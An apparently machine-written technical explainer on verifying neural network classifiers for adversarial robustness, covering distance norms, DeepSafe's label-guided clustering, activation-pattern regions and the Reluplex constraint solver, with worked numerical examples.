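# Testing neural networks for adversarial robustness: clustering, constraint solving and black-box search

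## What is being checked, and what the tester can see

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a set of sensor readings, and gives it one label from a fixed list. A network that labels an input correctly will often give a wrong label to a second input that differs only very slightly from the first. Researchers call the second input an adversarial example. A network is adversarially robust around an input, or throughout a larger set of inputs, if it has no adversarial examples there. A tester can look for adversarial examples, try to prove that none exist, or estimate how often they occur.

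Robustness matters most where a wrong label can cause physical harm. Much of the early work studied networks that read handwritten digits and a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The ACAS Xu networks take readings such as the distance to another aircraft and choose among turning instructions.

### Feed-forward classifiers

In a feed-forward network, numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction. The input layer holds the input itself, one number per pixel or per reading. Each node in the next layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, sums the results, adds a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write the step for a whole layer as

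V_i = ReLU(W_i · V_{i−1} + B_i)

where V_{i−1} is the list of values in the previous layer, W_i the table of weights and B_i the list of biases. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the activation function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Take a node with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. If it receives the values 1 and 3, the sum is 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the ReLU returns 0 (the node is inactive). If it receives 3 and 1, the sum is 5.5 and passes through unchanged (the node is active). As long as no node switches between these two states, the network as a whole is a linear function of its input and is easy to analyse. The difficulty comes from the switching.

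The last layer has one node for each label. Each node's value is the score for its label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score. Many networks convert the scores to probabilities in a final step called softmax, which keeps their order and so never changes which label ranks highest.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly classified image and looked for the smallest change that would give it a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a numerical optimiser that penalised both the size of the change and the network's error with respect to the chosen label. They found a very close adversarial example for every sample they tried, on every network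 they studied.

Random noise has a much weaker effect than adversarial changes. On one digit network with two hidden layers of 100 nodes each, adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, produced an error rate of 0% on the same network, so a tester who used only random noise would have passed it.

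Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the main cause of adversarial examples is how close to linear neural networks are. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a node sums 784 pixels (the size of a standard digit image) with weights of +1 or −1. If every pixel with weight +1 goes up by 0.01 and every pixel with weight −1 goes down by 0.01, the sum rises by 7.84. If every pixel instead moves by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift is about 0.28.

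### Measuring how close two inputs are

Suppose that an input (0.2, 0.7) becomes (0.5, 0.3). The first number has changed by 0.3 and the second by 0.4. Three distances are in common use:

- L1, the sum of the absolute changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7
- L2, the straight-line distance: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5
- L∞, the largest single change: 0.4

L∞ distance is never larger than L2 distance, and L2 is never larger than L1. Every point within L1 distance r of a centre is therefore also within L2 distance r, and every point within L2 distance r is also within L∞ distance r. The changed input above falls within a radius of 0.5 under L2 and L∞ but outside it under L1. In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) rely on this nesting when they choose a region by L2 distance and check it by L1. They print the inequality the wrong way round but correctly conclude that the checked part lies within the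 chosen region.

In high dimensions the three distances can differ greatly. A change of 0.01 to each of 784 pixels has an L∞ distance of 0.01, an L2 distance of 0.28 and an L1 distance of 7.84, so a radius means little unless the tester also states which distance it uses. Ideally the measure would follow human perception, as Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) acknowledge in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, but they note that in practice researchers use these distances and L0, which counts how many input values have changed.

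### Local robustness

Write N(x) for the label that the network gives to x. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, give the usual definition. A network is locally robust at a point x₀, for a radius ε, if

for every x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε implies N(x) = N(x₀)

where ‖x − x₀‖ is whichever distance the tester has chosen. The points within ε of x₀ form a region.

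The same condition can be stated using the margin, which *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) defines at x as the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels. The network is robust on the region exactly when the smallest margin in it is above zero. An attacker searches the region for a point where the margin is zero or less, while a verifier tries to prove that no such point exists.

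The formula compares N(x) with N(x₀), not with the correct label, so a network that gives x₀ and all its neighbours the same wrong label counts as robust there. The tester therefore starts from inputs whose correct labels are known, and calls a region safe only if the network provably gives every input in it the expected label. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) explains that no formal specification defines what an image shows; the standard is the label a person would give. The tester also has to assume that a person would give every point in the region the same label. If the region is too large for that to be true, some of the "failures" found in it will be correct answers.

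Katz and colleagues see two drawbacks in the local definition. It covers only one point at a time, and someone must choose ε for each point, since a point deep inside a class should tolerate larger changes than one near the edge. With a solver, the tester can at least find the largest safe ε at a given point by binary search.

### Why the global version fails

An obvious way to avoid choosing points is to demand the same thing everywhere:

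for every x and x′: ‖x − x′‖ < ε implies N(x) = N(x′)

Gopinath and colleagues call this notion of global robustness naive and object that it fails for points on legitimate boundaries between classes. Suppose an aircraft controller should advise a turn when another aircraft is within 1,000 metres and no change beyond that. Readings of 999.9 and 1,000.1 metres should then get different labels, even though they are close.

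In a continuous input space, the only networks that satisfy the formula are those that give every input the same label. If a network labels one input "turn" and another "no change", the straight line between them can be divided into steps shorter than ε. The formula requires the label to stay the same at each step, so the two ends would have to share a label, which they do not. This holds however small ε is, because a smaller ε only adds more steps.

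Two approaches avoid this problem. Katz and colleagues, in their paper on proving adversarial robustness, compare scores instead of labels. For any two inputs in a chosen domain that lie within a given distance of each other, the score of each label may differ by no more than a set amount. This allows boundaries as long as the scores change gradually across them. However, the solver must handle two copies of the network at once, which in 2017 limited their tool to networks with a few dozen nodes, compared with several hundred for the local version. Gopinath and colleagues keep the stricter condition on labels but apply it only inside regions that should lie away from the boundaries. They find these regions by label-guided clustering, which groups known inputs until each group has a single label.

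Targeted robustness is a weaker requirement, which guarantees only that no input in a region receives one particular wrong label. For example, the designers of a self-driving car might tolerate a network that mistakes a green light for yellow but need a guarantee that it never mistakes green for red.

### Testing and verification

Testing means running the network on selected inputs and checking the outputs. A single counterexample, a concrete input that violates the property, shows that a region is unsafe. Finding no counterexamples proves very little, because testers usually can't try most of the possible inputs. If each of the 784 pixels in a digit image can stay the same or move one grey level up or down, there are about 10^374 possible images, and a tester can run only a tiny fraction of them.

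Verification checks the region as a whole. A verifier uses the network's weights and formulas, and it can return a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". It is sound if it never reports an unsafe region as safe, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample.

Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete, because they estimate the range of each node separately. One of the constructions by Troxell and colleagues shows this with the difference ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s), where s ranges from −1 to 1. The first term ranges from 0 to 1.5 and the second from 0 to 1, so a verifier that treats them separately computes a lower bound of −1 for the difference. But both terms depend on the same s, and the difference never falls below 0. If the correct label's margin is this difference plus 0.1, the region is safe, but the verifier's lower bound is −0.9, so it returns "unknown".

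A method can also be complete but not sound. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) define completeness a little differently, as answering "safe" for every region that is safe. They observe that an ordinary search for adversarial examples is complete by this definition if the tester declares a region safe whenever the search finds none. This method is not sound, because the search can miss adversarial examples. Their main result, also about soundness, is that a proof about a network in exact arithmetic may not hold for the same network running on a real computer, which rounds its numbers.

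Methods that are both sound and complete can be slow. The *Reluplex* paper by Katz and colleagues shows that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known complete method can take exponentially long in the worst case. In practice, a verifier often hits its time limit. Troxell and colleagues note that search often exposes unsafe regions quickly, while safe ones are harder because the verifier must show that no counterexample exists. It therefore makes sense to search first and attempt a proof only if the search finds no counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on the latest round of a contest that compares verifiers on standard hardware.

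### Levels of access

*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes white-box from black-box access. With white-box access, the attacker can use the network's structure and components, such as its weights, while with black-box access the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the predictions. Each input, together with its prediction, is a query. A finer division of access helps testers.

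A tester who has the weights can run a verifier on the network or calculate its gradients, which show how a small change in each input would affect each score.

A tester who can see the model's scores but not its weights can still measure progress. If a small change to the input lowers the correct label's score from 9.1 to 8.7, it probably brought the input closer to being misclassified. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes score-based attacks as generally stronger than label-only ones. A tester who sees only labels can't detect any progress until the label changes. Label-only searches often need up to tens of thousands of queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

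A tester may also have labelled data but no access to the network. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) uses "grey-box" for access to similar training data but not the exact weights. Data alone cannot establish anything about a particular network, but the tester can use it to pick out regions where the label should be constant, or to train a substitute network and find adversarial examples for it. Those examples are worth trying on the real network, because Szegedy and colleagues found that a fairly large fraction of adversarial examples also fool a second network trained on entirely different images.

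Queries alone do not normally yield a proof, and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that known black-box attacks generally do not guarantee finding an adversarial example either. According to Wicker and colleagues, queries can yield a proof if the network's output can change only at a limited rate. For example, if the top label's lead can shrink by at most 10 per unit of distance, a measured lead of 2 rules out any change of label at distances below 0.2. However, the tester needs to know that limit, and a reliable one usually comes from the network's weights.

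DeepSafe's three steps need different levels of access to the network. Gopinath and colleagues describe the first step, clustering, as black-box because it uses only the data, so the same regions can be used for networks of quite different designs. The second step uses the network's scores at the centre of each region to decide which wrong label to check first. The third step runs the check with Reluplex, a constraint solver (a program that finds values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist), which needs every weight. If a company offers its network only through an online service, an outside tester could complete the first step and perhaps the second, but not the third.

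Most of these tools appeared within a short period. After adversarial examples were discovered in 2013, researchers concentrated on finding them around individual inputs. In 2016, Huang and colleagues posted a method that divides a region into discrete steps and searches it exhaustively. Reluplex followed in February 2017. DeepSafe and the feature-guided testing of Wicker and colleagues both appeared that October. Feature-guided testing alters visually prominent parts of an image without using the network's structure or weights. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of *DeepSafe* in 2018.

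| What the tester can see | Available procedure | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Constraint solver or other verifier | Proof or counterexample; sometimes "unknown" or a timeout |
| Weights | Search guided by gradients | Counterexample, or no conclusion |
| Scores | Search guided by changes in the scores | Counterexample, or no conclusion |
| Labels only | Search for the point where the label flips | Counterexample, or no conclusion |
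| Labels only | Random sampling within a region | Estimated failure rate, and any counterexamples drawn |
| Labelled data only | Clustering; attacks on a substitute network | Regions and inputs to try; no proof, counterexample or rate for the real network |

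## Choosing regions where the answer should not change

Testing and verification both need a region in which every input should get the same label. Researchers usually use the ball of all points within a fixed distance ε of each test input, most often measured in the L∞ norm.

### Fixed balls around test inputs

Katz and colleagues saw two drawbacks in local robustness that also apply here. The radius is arbitrary, and a proof about the balls doesn't cover the space between them.

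*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) calls this approach "data as specification" and measures how much it leaves out, using MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. For every digit, the two most similar images are well over 0.05 apart in L∞ distance. The largest radius in the 2021 round of the verification contest was 0.05, so a ball of that size around one image of a 3 contains no other image of a 3 in the collection.

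Larger balls soon include adversarial examples. Geng and colleagues show a test image of a 1 together with the training image closest to it. Changing the training image by an L∞ distance of only 0.2 makes the network label it an 8. The test image is further away than that, so any ball around the training image that includes the test image also includes the mislabelled one. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that balls with a radius of 0.2 cover none of the MNIST test images.

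The share of unseen test inputs that fall inside the checked regions is a more informative measure of coverage than the regions' volume. A ball with an L∞ radius of 0.05 is a box with sides of at most 0.1, so in 784 dimensions it fills at most 10^−784 of the space of possible images, but nearly all of that space is meaningless static.

The regions are still usually balls of fixed radius. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) compares six definitions of robustness, all of which use the points within a fixed distance ε of an input. It proposes a seventh measure, which uses hypothesis tests to estimate a probability of failure. The "global" in the title refers to statistical guarantees, not to a new way of choosing regions.

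### Label-guided clustering

DeepSafe uses labelled data to set the location and size of each region. It builds on k-means, a common method for sorting points into k groups. K-means starts with k random points as centres and assigns every data point to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the mean of its assigned points (the centroid) and repeats both steps until no point changes group.

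Ordinary k-means ignores labels, so a group can contain several. Gopinath and colleagues use the labels to decide how many groups to make and when to stop:

1. Collect every input with a known correct label, including validation and test data.
2. Run k-means with k equal to the number of different labels.
3. Find each cluster that contains more than one label, and run k-means on that cluster alone, with k equal to the number of labels inside it.
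4. Repeat step 3 until every cluster contains a single label.
5. For each cluster, measure the distance from the centroid to every member. The largest of these distances is R and the mean is r. Use r as the radius of the region.
6. Calculate each cluster's density, n/r, where n is the number of members. Rank the clusters by density and drop the sparse ones.

A tester without labelled data can generate random inputs and let a trained network label them, but someone then has to check the labels.

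Step 5 limits how much outliers enlarge the region. If a cluster has nine members at a distance of 1 from the centroid and one at a distance of 5, then R is 5 but r is 1.4. A ball of radius 5 would be mostly empty of data and might extend into a neighbouring class. However, the smaller ball leaves out the edge of the cluster, where Gopinath and colleagues expect adversarial examples to be most common.

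### A worked example

Suppose there are six known inputs, each a pair of numbers. Four are stars, at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (6,8), and two are circles, at (5,5) and (6,5). We measure the distance between inputs with the L2 norm.

There are two labels, so k is 2. K-means puts (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) in one cluster and the other three points in another. The cluster near the origin contains only stars, so it is not split further. The other contains one star and two circles, so k-means runs on it again with k = 2 and separates the star at (6,8) from the two circles. Every cluster now has only one label, so the splitting stops.

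The star cluster has its centroid at (1/3, 1/3). The point (0,0) is 0.471 away, and (1,0) and (0,1) are each 0.745 away, so R is 0.745 and r is (0.471 + 0.745 + 0.745)/3 = 0.654. The density is 3/0.654 = 4.59.

| Cluster | Centroid | Largest distance R | Mean distance r | Density n/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) | (0.333, 0.333) | 0.745 | 0.654 | 4.59 |
| Circles (5,5), (6,5) | (5.5, 5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
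| Star (6,8) | (6, 8) | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The tester drops the single point because it has no radius and therefore no region to check. The tester checks the star cluster first because it is denser.

Of the three stars that produced the star region, only (0,0) lies inside it, because the other two are further than r from the centroid. Using the mean distance as the radius always leaves some members outside, unless all of them are equally far from the centroid.

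The ranking also depends on the definition of density. DeepSafe counts points per unit of distance, n/r. Counting points per unit of area would give 3/(π × 0.654²) = 2.23 for the stars and 2/(π × 0.5²) = 2.55 for the circles, which reverses the order. The gap between the two definitions widens in more dimensions, because volume grows with a higher power of the radius. The value n/r is best treated as a rough way to choose which clusters to check first. It cannot be compared across datasets, because it depends on the units of the data.

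### The cluster hypothesis

The method depends on an assumption about the points between the known inputs. For a cluster with centroid cen, radius r and label l, Gopinath and colleagues state it as

‖x − cen‖ ≤ r implies label(x) = l

where label(x) is the true label of x, not the label the network gives. If the hypothesis holds for a cluster, any input in the region that the network labels differently is a genuine adversarial example. If it fails, the network may be right and the region wrong.

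Clustering shows only that the known members of the cluster share a label, which does not prove the hypothesis. The ball may even contain known inputs from other classes. K-means only assigns each point to its nearest centroid, so a circle that is closest to its own centroid can still lie within r of a star centroid if the star cluster is wide. The tester can check for this with little computation by measuring the distance from each centroid to every known input with a different label, then shrink or drop any region that contains one.

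Gopinath and colleagues defend the hypothesis by arguing that clusters are reliable close to known inputs, even though clustering would make a poor classifier for inputs in general. A network learns to rely on certain features and ignore others. This helps it with new data, but they argue that it also tends to make the network inaccurate very close to inputs it already handles correctly. They treat the cluster's label as correct in those small neighbourhoods and test the network against it. They accept that irrelevant attributes can distort the clusters and that unrepresentative data can give a region the wrong label.

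### L1 or L2

The distance metric affects which inputs count as neighbours. Gopinath and colleagues used L2 to cluster the five-number inputs of ACAS Xu and L1 to cluster the 784-pixel images of MNIST, citing findings that L2 is less useful in higher dimensions.

The underlying problem is distance concentration, the tendency of all pairwise distances in high-dimensional data to become almost equal (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010). Assigning a point to its nearest centroid then means little, because the furthest centroid is almost as close.

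Distances between random inputs become more alike as the inputs get longer. Suppose each input consists of independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. With five numbers per input, the standard deviation of the distance between two inputs is about 32% of the mean in L1 and 28% in L2. With 784 numbers, it is about 2.5% in L1 and 2.1% in L2, so L1 has only a slight advantage. The effect is weaker in real images because neighbouring pixels tend to change together. Switching to L1 is a sensible precaution when each input contains many numbers, but it doesn't solve the problem.

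Changing the distance measure can also move the centre. The mean of a cluster minimises the sum of squared L2 distances to its members, while the median of each coordinate minimises the sum of L1 distances. For the three stars near the origin, the median is (0,0) and the mean L1 distance from it is 0.667. Using L1 therefore gives a diamond around (0,0) instead of the L2 disc around (1/3, 1/3).

### Warning signs

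Clusters with only one or a few members suggest that the data do not support regions of a useful size. Gopinath and colleagues distinguish two causes. If the surrounding inputs are sparse, the developers may need to collect more data there and retrain the network. If the surrounding inputs are dense, noise or redundant attributes are probably making the algorithm split clusters repeatedly, and the researchers recommend clustering on fewer, more relevant attributes. On MNIST, about 40% of the clusters had a single member, compared with 2% on ACAS Xu.

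Overlap between clusters with different labels is more serious, because the hypothesis then assigns two labels to the same points. Two balls overlap if the distance between their centroids is less than the sum of their radii. In the worked example, the centroids of the two regions are 6.96 apart and the radii add up to 1.15, so the regions do not overlap. Shrinking the radius from R to r removes some overlaps, but not necessarily all.

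In a low-density cluster, a few widely spread inputs are the only evidence for how a large region should be labelled. DeepSafe sets no minimum density. Gopinath and colleagues checked the densest clusters on each network, so their results describe the parts of the input space where the hypothesis was most likely to hold.

### Measured separation between classes

A tester who prefers balls around individual inputs can still use data to limit the radius. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls a dataset r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Balls of radius r around inputs from different classes can then touch at their edges but not overlap.

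In the worked example, the closest star and circle are (6,8) and (6,5), which are 3 apart, so the data are 1.5-separated. A ball of radius 1.5 around each of the six points would be more than twice as wide as either cluster region, and (6,8) would have its own region. Clustering is more cautious because it requires several inputs with the same label to lie close together, whereas separation requires only that no known input with another label is nearby.

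Yang and colleagues measured the L∞ separation of four image datasets and compared it with the radius that researchers usually allow an attacker. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object and animal), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from a subset of ImageNet's classes).

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test input to a training input of another class | Smallest distance between classes, training data | Usual attack radius ε |
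|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

In every row, the distance between classes is more than twice the attack radius, so balls of the usual size around examples from different classes do not overlap. The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training examples: two identical images with different labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet had three duplicated pairs and two very noisy images. Such duplicates would also cause trouble for label-guided clustering, because it cannot separate identical inputs by distance. *OCCAM* (2024) found similar separation between the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet in the features computed by three different networks, under L1, L2 and L∞.

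Yang and colleagues also prove that if the classes are r-separated, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. The classifier gives each point the label of the nearest class. An input moved by at most r is still within r of its own class. Because it started at least 2r from every other class, it is still at least r from each of them, so its own class remains the nearest. The proof requires the full set of possible inputs in each class, which nobody has, but it answers the objection that robustness at these radii must reduce accuracy. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) relies on the same argument and extends class separation from adversarial changes to corrupted inputs.

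Half the measured separation is an upper limit for the radius and is often too large. Each new input can only lower the smallest distance between classes, so a measurement on a sample tends to overstate the true separation. People may also stop recognising an image long before it reaches another class. At an L∞ radius of 0.5, any image can be turned into the same uniform grey. Half the MNIST separation is about 0.37, which lets an attacker remove most of the contrast in a digit.

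### Regions defined by active neurons

Classes usually have more complicated shapes than balls, so another group of methods derives the shape of the region from the network. A ReLU network is linear until a node switches state, so a list of active and inactive nodes defines a region that is easy to describe.

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a small network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two labels. In its first hidden layer, node A computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and node B computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Suppose that A is active and B is inactive. Then

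x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0

and the rest of the network reduces to a score of 0.5(x₁ − x₂) for label 1 and −0.5(x₁ − x₂) for label 2. Since x₁ − x₂ is positive, label 1 always wins. The region is a wedge that extends without limit and contains both (1, −1) and (100, −500). No ball could cover it.

In a larger network, the method starts with one input and records the state of every node as a condition. It then works back from the last layer, removing as many conditions as it can and using a constraint solver to check each time whether the label is still guaranteed. If the remaining conditions fix every node that feeds into another fixed node, each condition is a linear inequality and the region is convex. Such a region is simple to analyse, but it may cover only the starting input and a few close neighbours. On an ACAS Xu network, Gopinath and colleagues proved 3,600 such regions, which together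 covered 5,532 known inputs, or about 1.5 each.

They obtained much wider coverage by fixing nodes in a single intermediate layer and leaving the earlier ones free. The region is then a union of convex pieces. They trained a decision tree to predict the label from the states of the nodes in that layer, then checked promising branches with the solver. One pattern for the "clear of conflict" advisory matched 109,417 of the 384,221 known inputs. The pattern failed the solver's check, and the proof succeeded only after they added further conditions in two rounds, which can only have reduced the pattern's coverage.

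A region of this kind guarantees that the network's label is constant, but the label may be wrong. Gopinath and colleagues took an image of a 1 that an MNIST network had labelled 2, and used the image's activation pattern to find a box of images that the network also mislabels as 2. Such regions help diagnose errors, but the tester still needs labelled data to recognise that a region is mislabelled. The regions are also specific to one network and change when it is retrained, whereas DeepSafe's clusters depend only on the data.

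### Patterns shared by a whole class

Geng and colleagues use labelled data to find an activation pattern that most inputs of a class share. For each node, they count how often it is active across the training images of, say, the digit 1. With a threshold δ of 0.99, the pattern requires a node to be active if it was active for at least 99% of those images, requires it to be inactive if it was active for at most 1%, and leaves all other nodes unconstrained.

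Lowering δ adds nodes to the pattern and shrinks the region. The results for the digit 1, which has 1,135 images in the MNIST test set, show the trade-off.

| δ | Images of a 1 that match the pattern | Images of other digits that match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

At δ = 1.00 the patterns are too loose, and for any two digits Geng and colleagues could construct an input that matches both patterns. At 0.99 they proved that no input can match two. They also proved that the network labels every input that matches the 0.99 pattern for 1 as a 1. This region contains 84% of the test images of a 1, while fixed balls around the training images contain none. However, four images of other digits match the 0.99 pattern for 2.

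A pattern can also be combined with a ball. Geng and colleagues took seven balls from the 2021 verification contest that were known to contain adversarial examples. They proved that the inputs matching the 0.99 pattern were safe in all seven balls at a radius of 0.05 and in six of them at 0.3. The adversarial examples are still in the balls and still fool the network, but the proof excludes them because they do not match the pattern. The proof therefore protects a user only if the deployed system checks each input against the pattern and rejects those that do not match.

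In later work, Geng and colleagues look for the smallest pattern that still guarantees the label, since removing each node from the pattern makes the region larger. They remove one node at a time and use Marabou, a neural network verifier, to check whether the label is still guaranteed. For the digit 0 on one MNIST network, this reduced the pattern from 751 nodes to 480 and raised its coverage of the test images from 72% to 99%, with 751 calls to the verifier. A faster version that chooses nodes at random reached 93% coverage with 33 calls.

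They also compared the different kinds of region on ACAS Xu, using the inputs that should produce the advisory "weak left" in one type of encounter. These inputs form an irregular shape. Boxes around three reference points covered 4.23% of it, and a single pattern learned from the same three points covered 10.61%. Learning the pattern from the whole area raised this to 26.36%, and removing unnecessary nodes raised it to 32.43%, which still left about two-thirds of the area without a guarantee.

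The method is also limited by network size. Geng and colleagues estimated patterns for VGG-19, a large image classifier, from 8,192 of its nodes, but no verifier could check them. They generated 100 adversarial examples per image with each of two standard attacks, and none matched the expected pattern. However, neither attack was designed to imitate that pattern, so an attacker who knew about the check might do better.

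## Turning a region into a question for a constraint solver

Once the tester has a region and its expected label, the remaining task is to find out whether the network gives that label to every input in the region. DeepSafe does this by searching for a counterexample, one wrong label at a time. For a cluster with centroid cen, radius r and label l, and for one wrong label l′, Gopinath and colleagues put this formula to the solver:

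there is an x such that ‖x − cen‖ ≤ r and score(x, l′) ≥ score(x, l)

If the solver finds such an x, the formula is satisfiable and the solver returns x. If it proves that no such x exists, the formula is unsatisfiable. The scores are the network's outputs before softmax. In ACAS Xu networks, the lowest score marks the best advisory, so the tester reverses the second inequality.

### What each answer proves

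An unsatisfiable formula means that l scores strictly higher than l′ at every point in the region. The network therefore never outputs l′ there, so it has targeted robustness against l′ in that region. Each of the other wrong labels needs its own formula. A digit classifier needs nine formulas per region in total, and ACAS Xu, with five advisories, needs four. If all the formulas are unsatisfiable, l has the highest score throughout the region and the region is safe.

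Gopinath and colleagues add that the cluster hypothesis then also holds. This conclusion is too strong, because the hypothesis is about true labels and the solver has checked only the network's scores.

An unsatisfiable formula proves targeted robustness against the wrong label under test, l′, but a satisfiable formula does not disprove it. Suppose the solver returns a point x where the expected label scores 4, l′ scores 5 and a third label scores 7. The network outputs the third label at x, so the region is unsafe, but x does not show that the network ever outputs l′. A tester who needs to know whether a network can mistake green for red can add the condition that "red" scores at least as high as every other label. These comparisons are linear, so the solver can handle them.

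The solution x may also produce an exact tie between labels, since the formula uses ≥. The network's label then depends on its rule for ties, so the tester should run the network on x before recording a misclassification.

Gopinath and colleagues try the wrong labels in descending order of their scores at the centroid. If the expected label scores 9 there, a second label 7 and a third 1, the second is closer to the first and so more likely to overtake it somewhere in the region. Reluplex usually finishes faster on satisfiable questions than on unsatisfiable ones, so this order tends to expose an unsafe region early. It is only a rule of thumb, since the score of an unlikely label may rise steeply close to the centroid. The questions are independent, so a tester with enough computers can run them all at once.

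### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLU nodes and two labels, A and B:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + 0.5·x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

score A = h1

score B = 2·h2 + 0.3

At the input (1, 0), h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, so A scores 1, B scores 0.3 and the network outputs A. The region is centred on (1, 0), with an L1 radius of 0.4 and A as the expected label. In two dimensions an L1 ball is a diamond, and this one has corners at (0.6, 0), (1.4, 0), (1, 0.4) and (1, −0.4). B is the only wrong label, so the solver only has to check whether B scores at least as high as A anywhere in the diamond.

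The sum x1 + 0.5·x2 is never below 0.6 in the diamond. Node h1 is therefore always active, and A's score is simply x1 + 0.5·x2. The sum x1 + x2 − 1 ranges from −0.4 to 0.4, so h2 can be in either state, which gives two cases:

- If h2 is inactive, B scores 0.3 and A scores at least 0.6. There is no solution.
- If h2 is active, B scores 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 1.7, and B's lead over A is x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1.7. This is largest at the top corner, (1, 0.4), where it is −0.1. There is no solution.

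Both cases are unsatisfiable, so the region is safe. Bounding the two scores separately would not have shown this. A scores at least 0.6 and B at most 1.1, so the ranges overlap, but A's lowest score and B's highest occur at different points.

At a radius of 0.5, the top corner moves to (1, 0.5), where A scores 1.25 and B scores 1.3. The formula is now satisfiable, so the region is unsafe. The solver's answer changes at a radius of 0.7/1.5, or about 0.467.

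### Writing the region as constraints

Reluplex is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas about numbers or other objects can all hold at once. It accepts linear constraints and ReLU constraints. Each weighted sum in the network is a linear equation and the comparison of two scores is a linear inequality, so only the distance takes some work to express in this form.

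An L∞ ball is the simplest region to encode, because each input has only a lower and an upper limit. An L1 ball involves absolute values, and the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes work that encodes them with ReLUs, using the fact that |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). Linear constraints alone are enough when the distance only has an upper limit. The tester gives each input an extra variable that must be at least x − cen and at least cen − x, then requires these variables to add up to at most r. An L2 ball involves squares, which Reluplex cannot express.

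### How Reluplex searches

The name Reluplex combines ReLU with simplex, a standard method for solving linear constraints. Simplex gives every variable a trial value that satisfies the equations but may break some of the upper and lower limits. It then moves a variable that is outside its limits back within them, adjusting the variables that depend on it. If that variable is itself calculated from others, simplex first rearranges the equations to make a different variable the dependent one, a step called a pivot. The search succeeds when every variable is within its limits. It fails when a variable is outside its limits and none of the variables it depends on has room to move in the required direction.

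Simplex cannot express a ReLU. A general-purpose solver can treat each ReLU as either active or inactive and solve a separate linear problem for every combination, as in the two cases above. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU nodes, which gives about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

Reluplex puts off these choices for as long as it can. Katz and colleagues represent each ReLU node by two variables, which we can call b (the sum that enters the node) and f (the value that leaves it). The linear equations connect b to the previous layer and f to the next one. At first nothing forces f to equal ReLU(b). The search then runs as follows:

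1. Use simplex to bring every variable within its limits, ignoring the ReLUs. If this is impossible, the current case has no solution.
2. Look for a node where f differs from ReLU(b). If there is none, the current values are a solution.
3. Repair one such node by changing b to match f, or f to match ReLU(b). Return to step 1, because the repair may have pushed other variables outside their limits.
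4. If the same node has already needed five repairs, split on it. Solve one case in which b is at least 0 and f equals b, and another in which b is at most 0 and f is 0.

Katz and colleagues chose the limit of five by experiment. They show how the search can succeed without any split, using a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They ask for an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0. Simplex raises the output to 0.5 by setting f to 0.5 at the first node, but b there is still 0. The repair sets b to 0.5, which also changes x to 0.5 and b at the second node to −0.5. The second node's f is already 0, which is correct for a negative b. Every constraint now holds, so the search returns x = 0.5.

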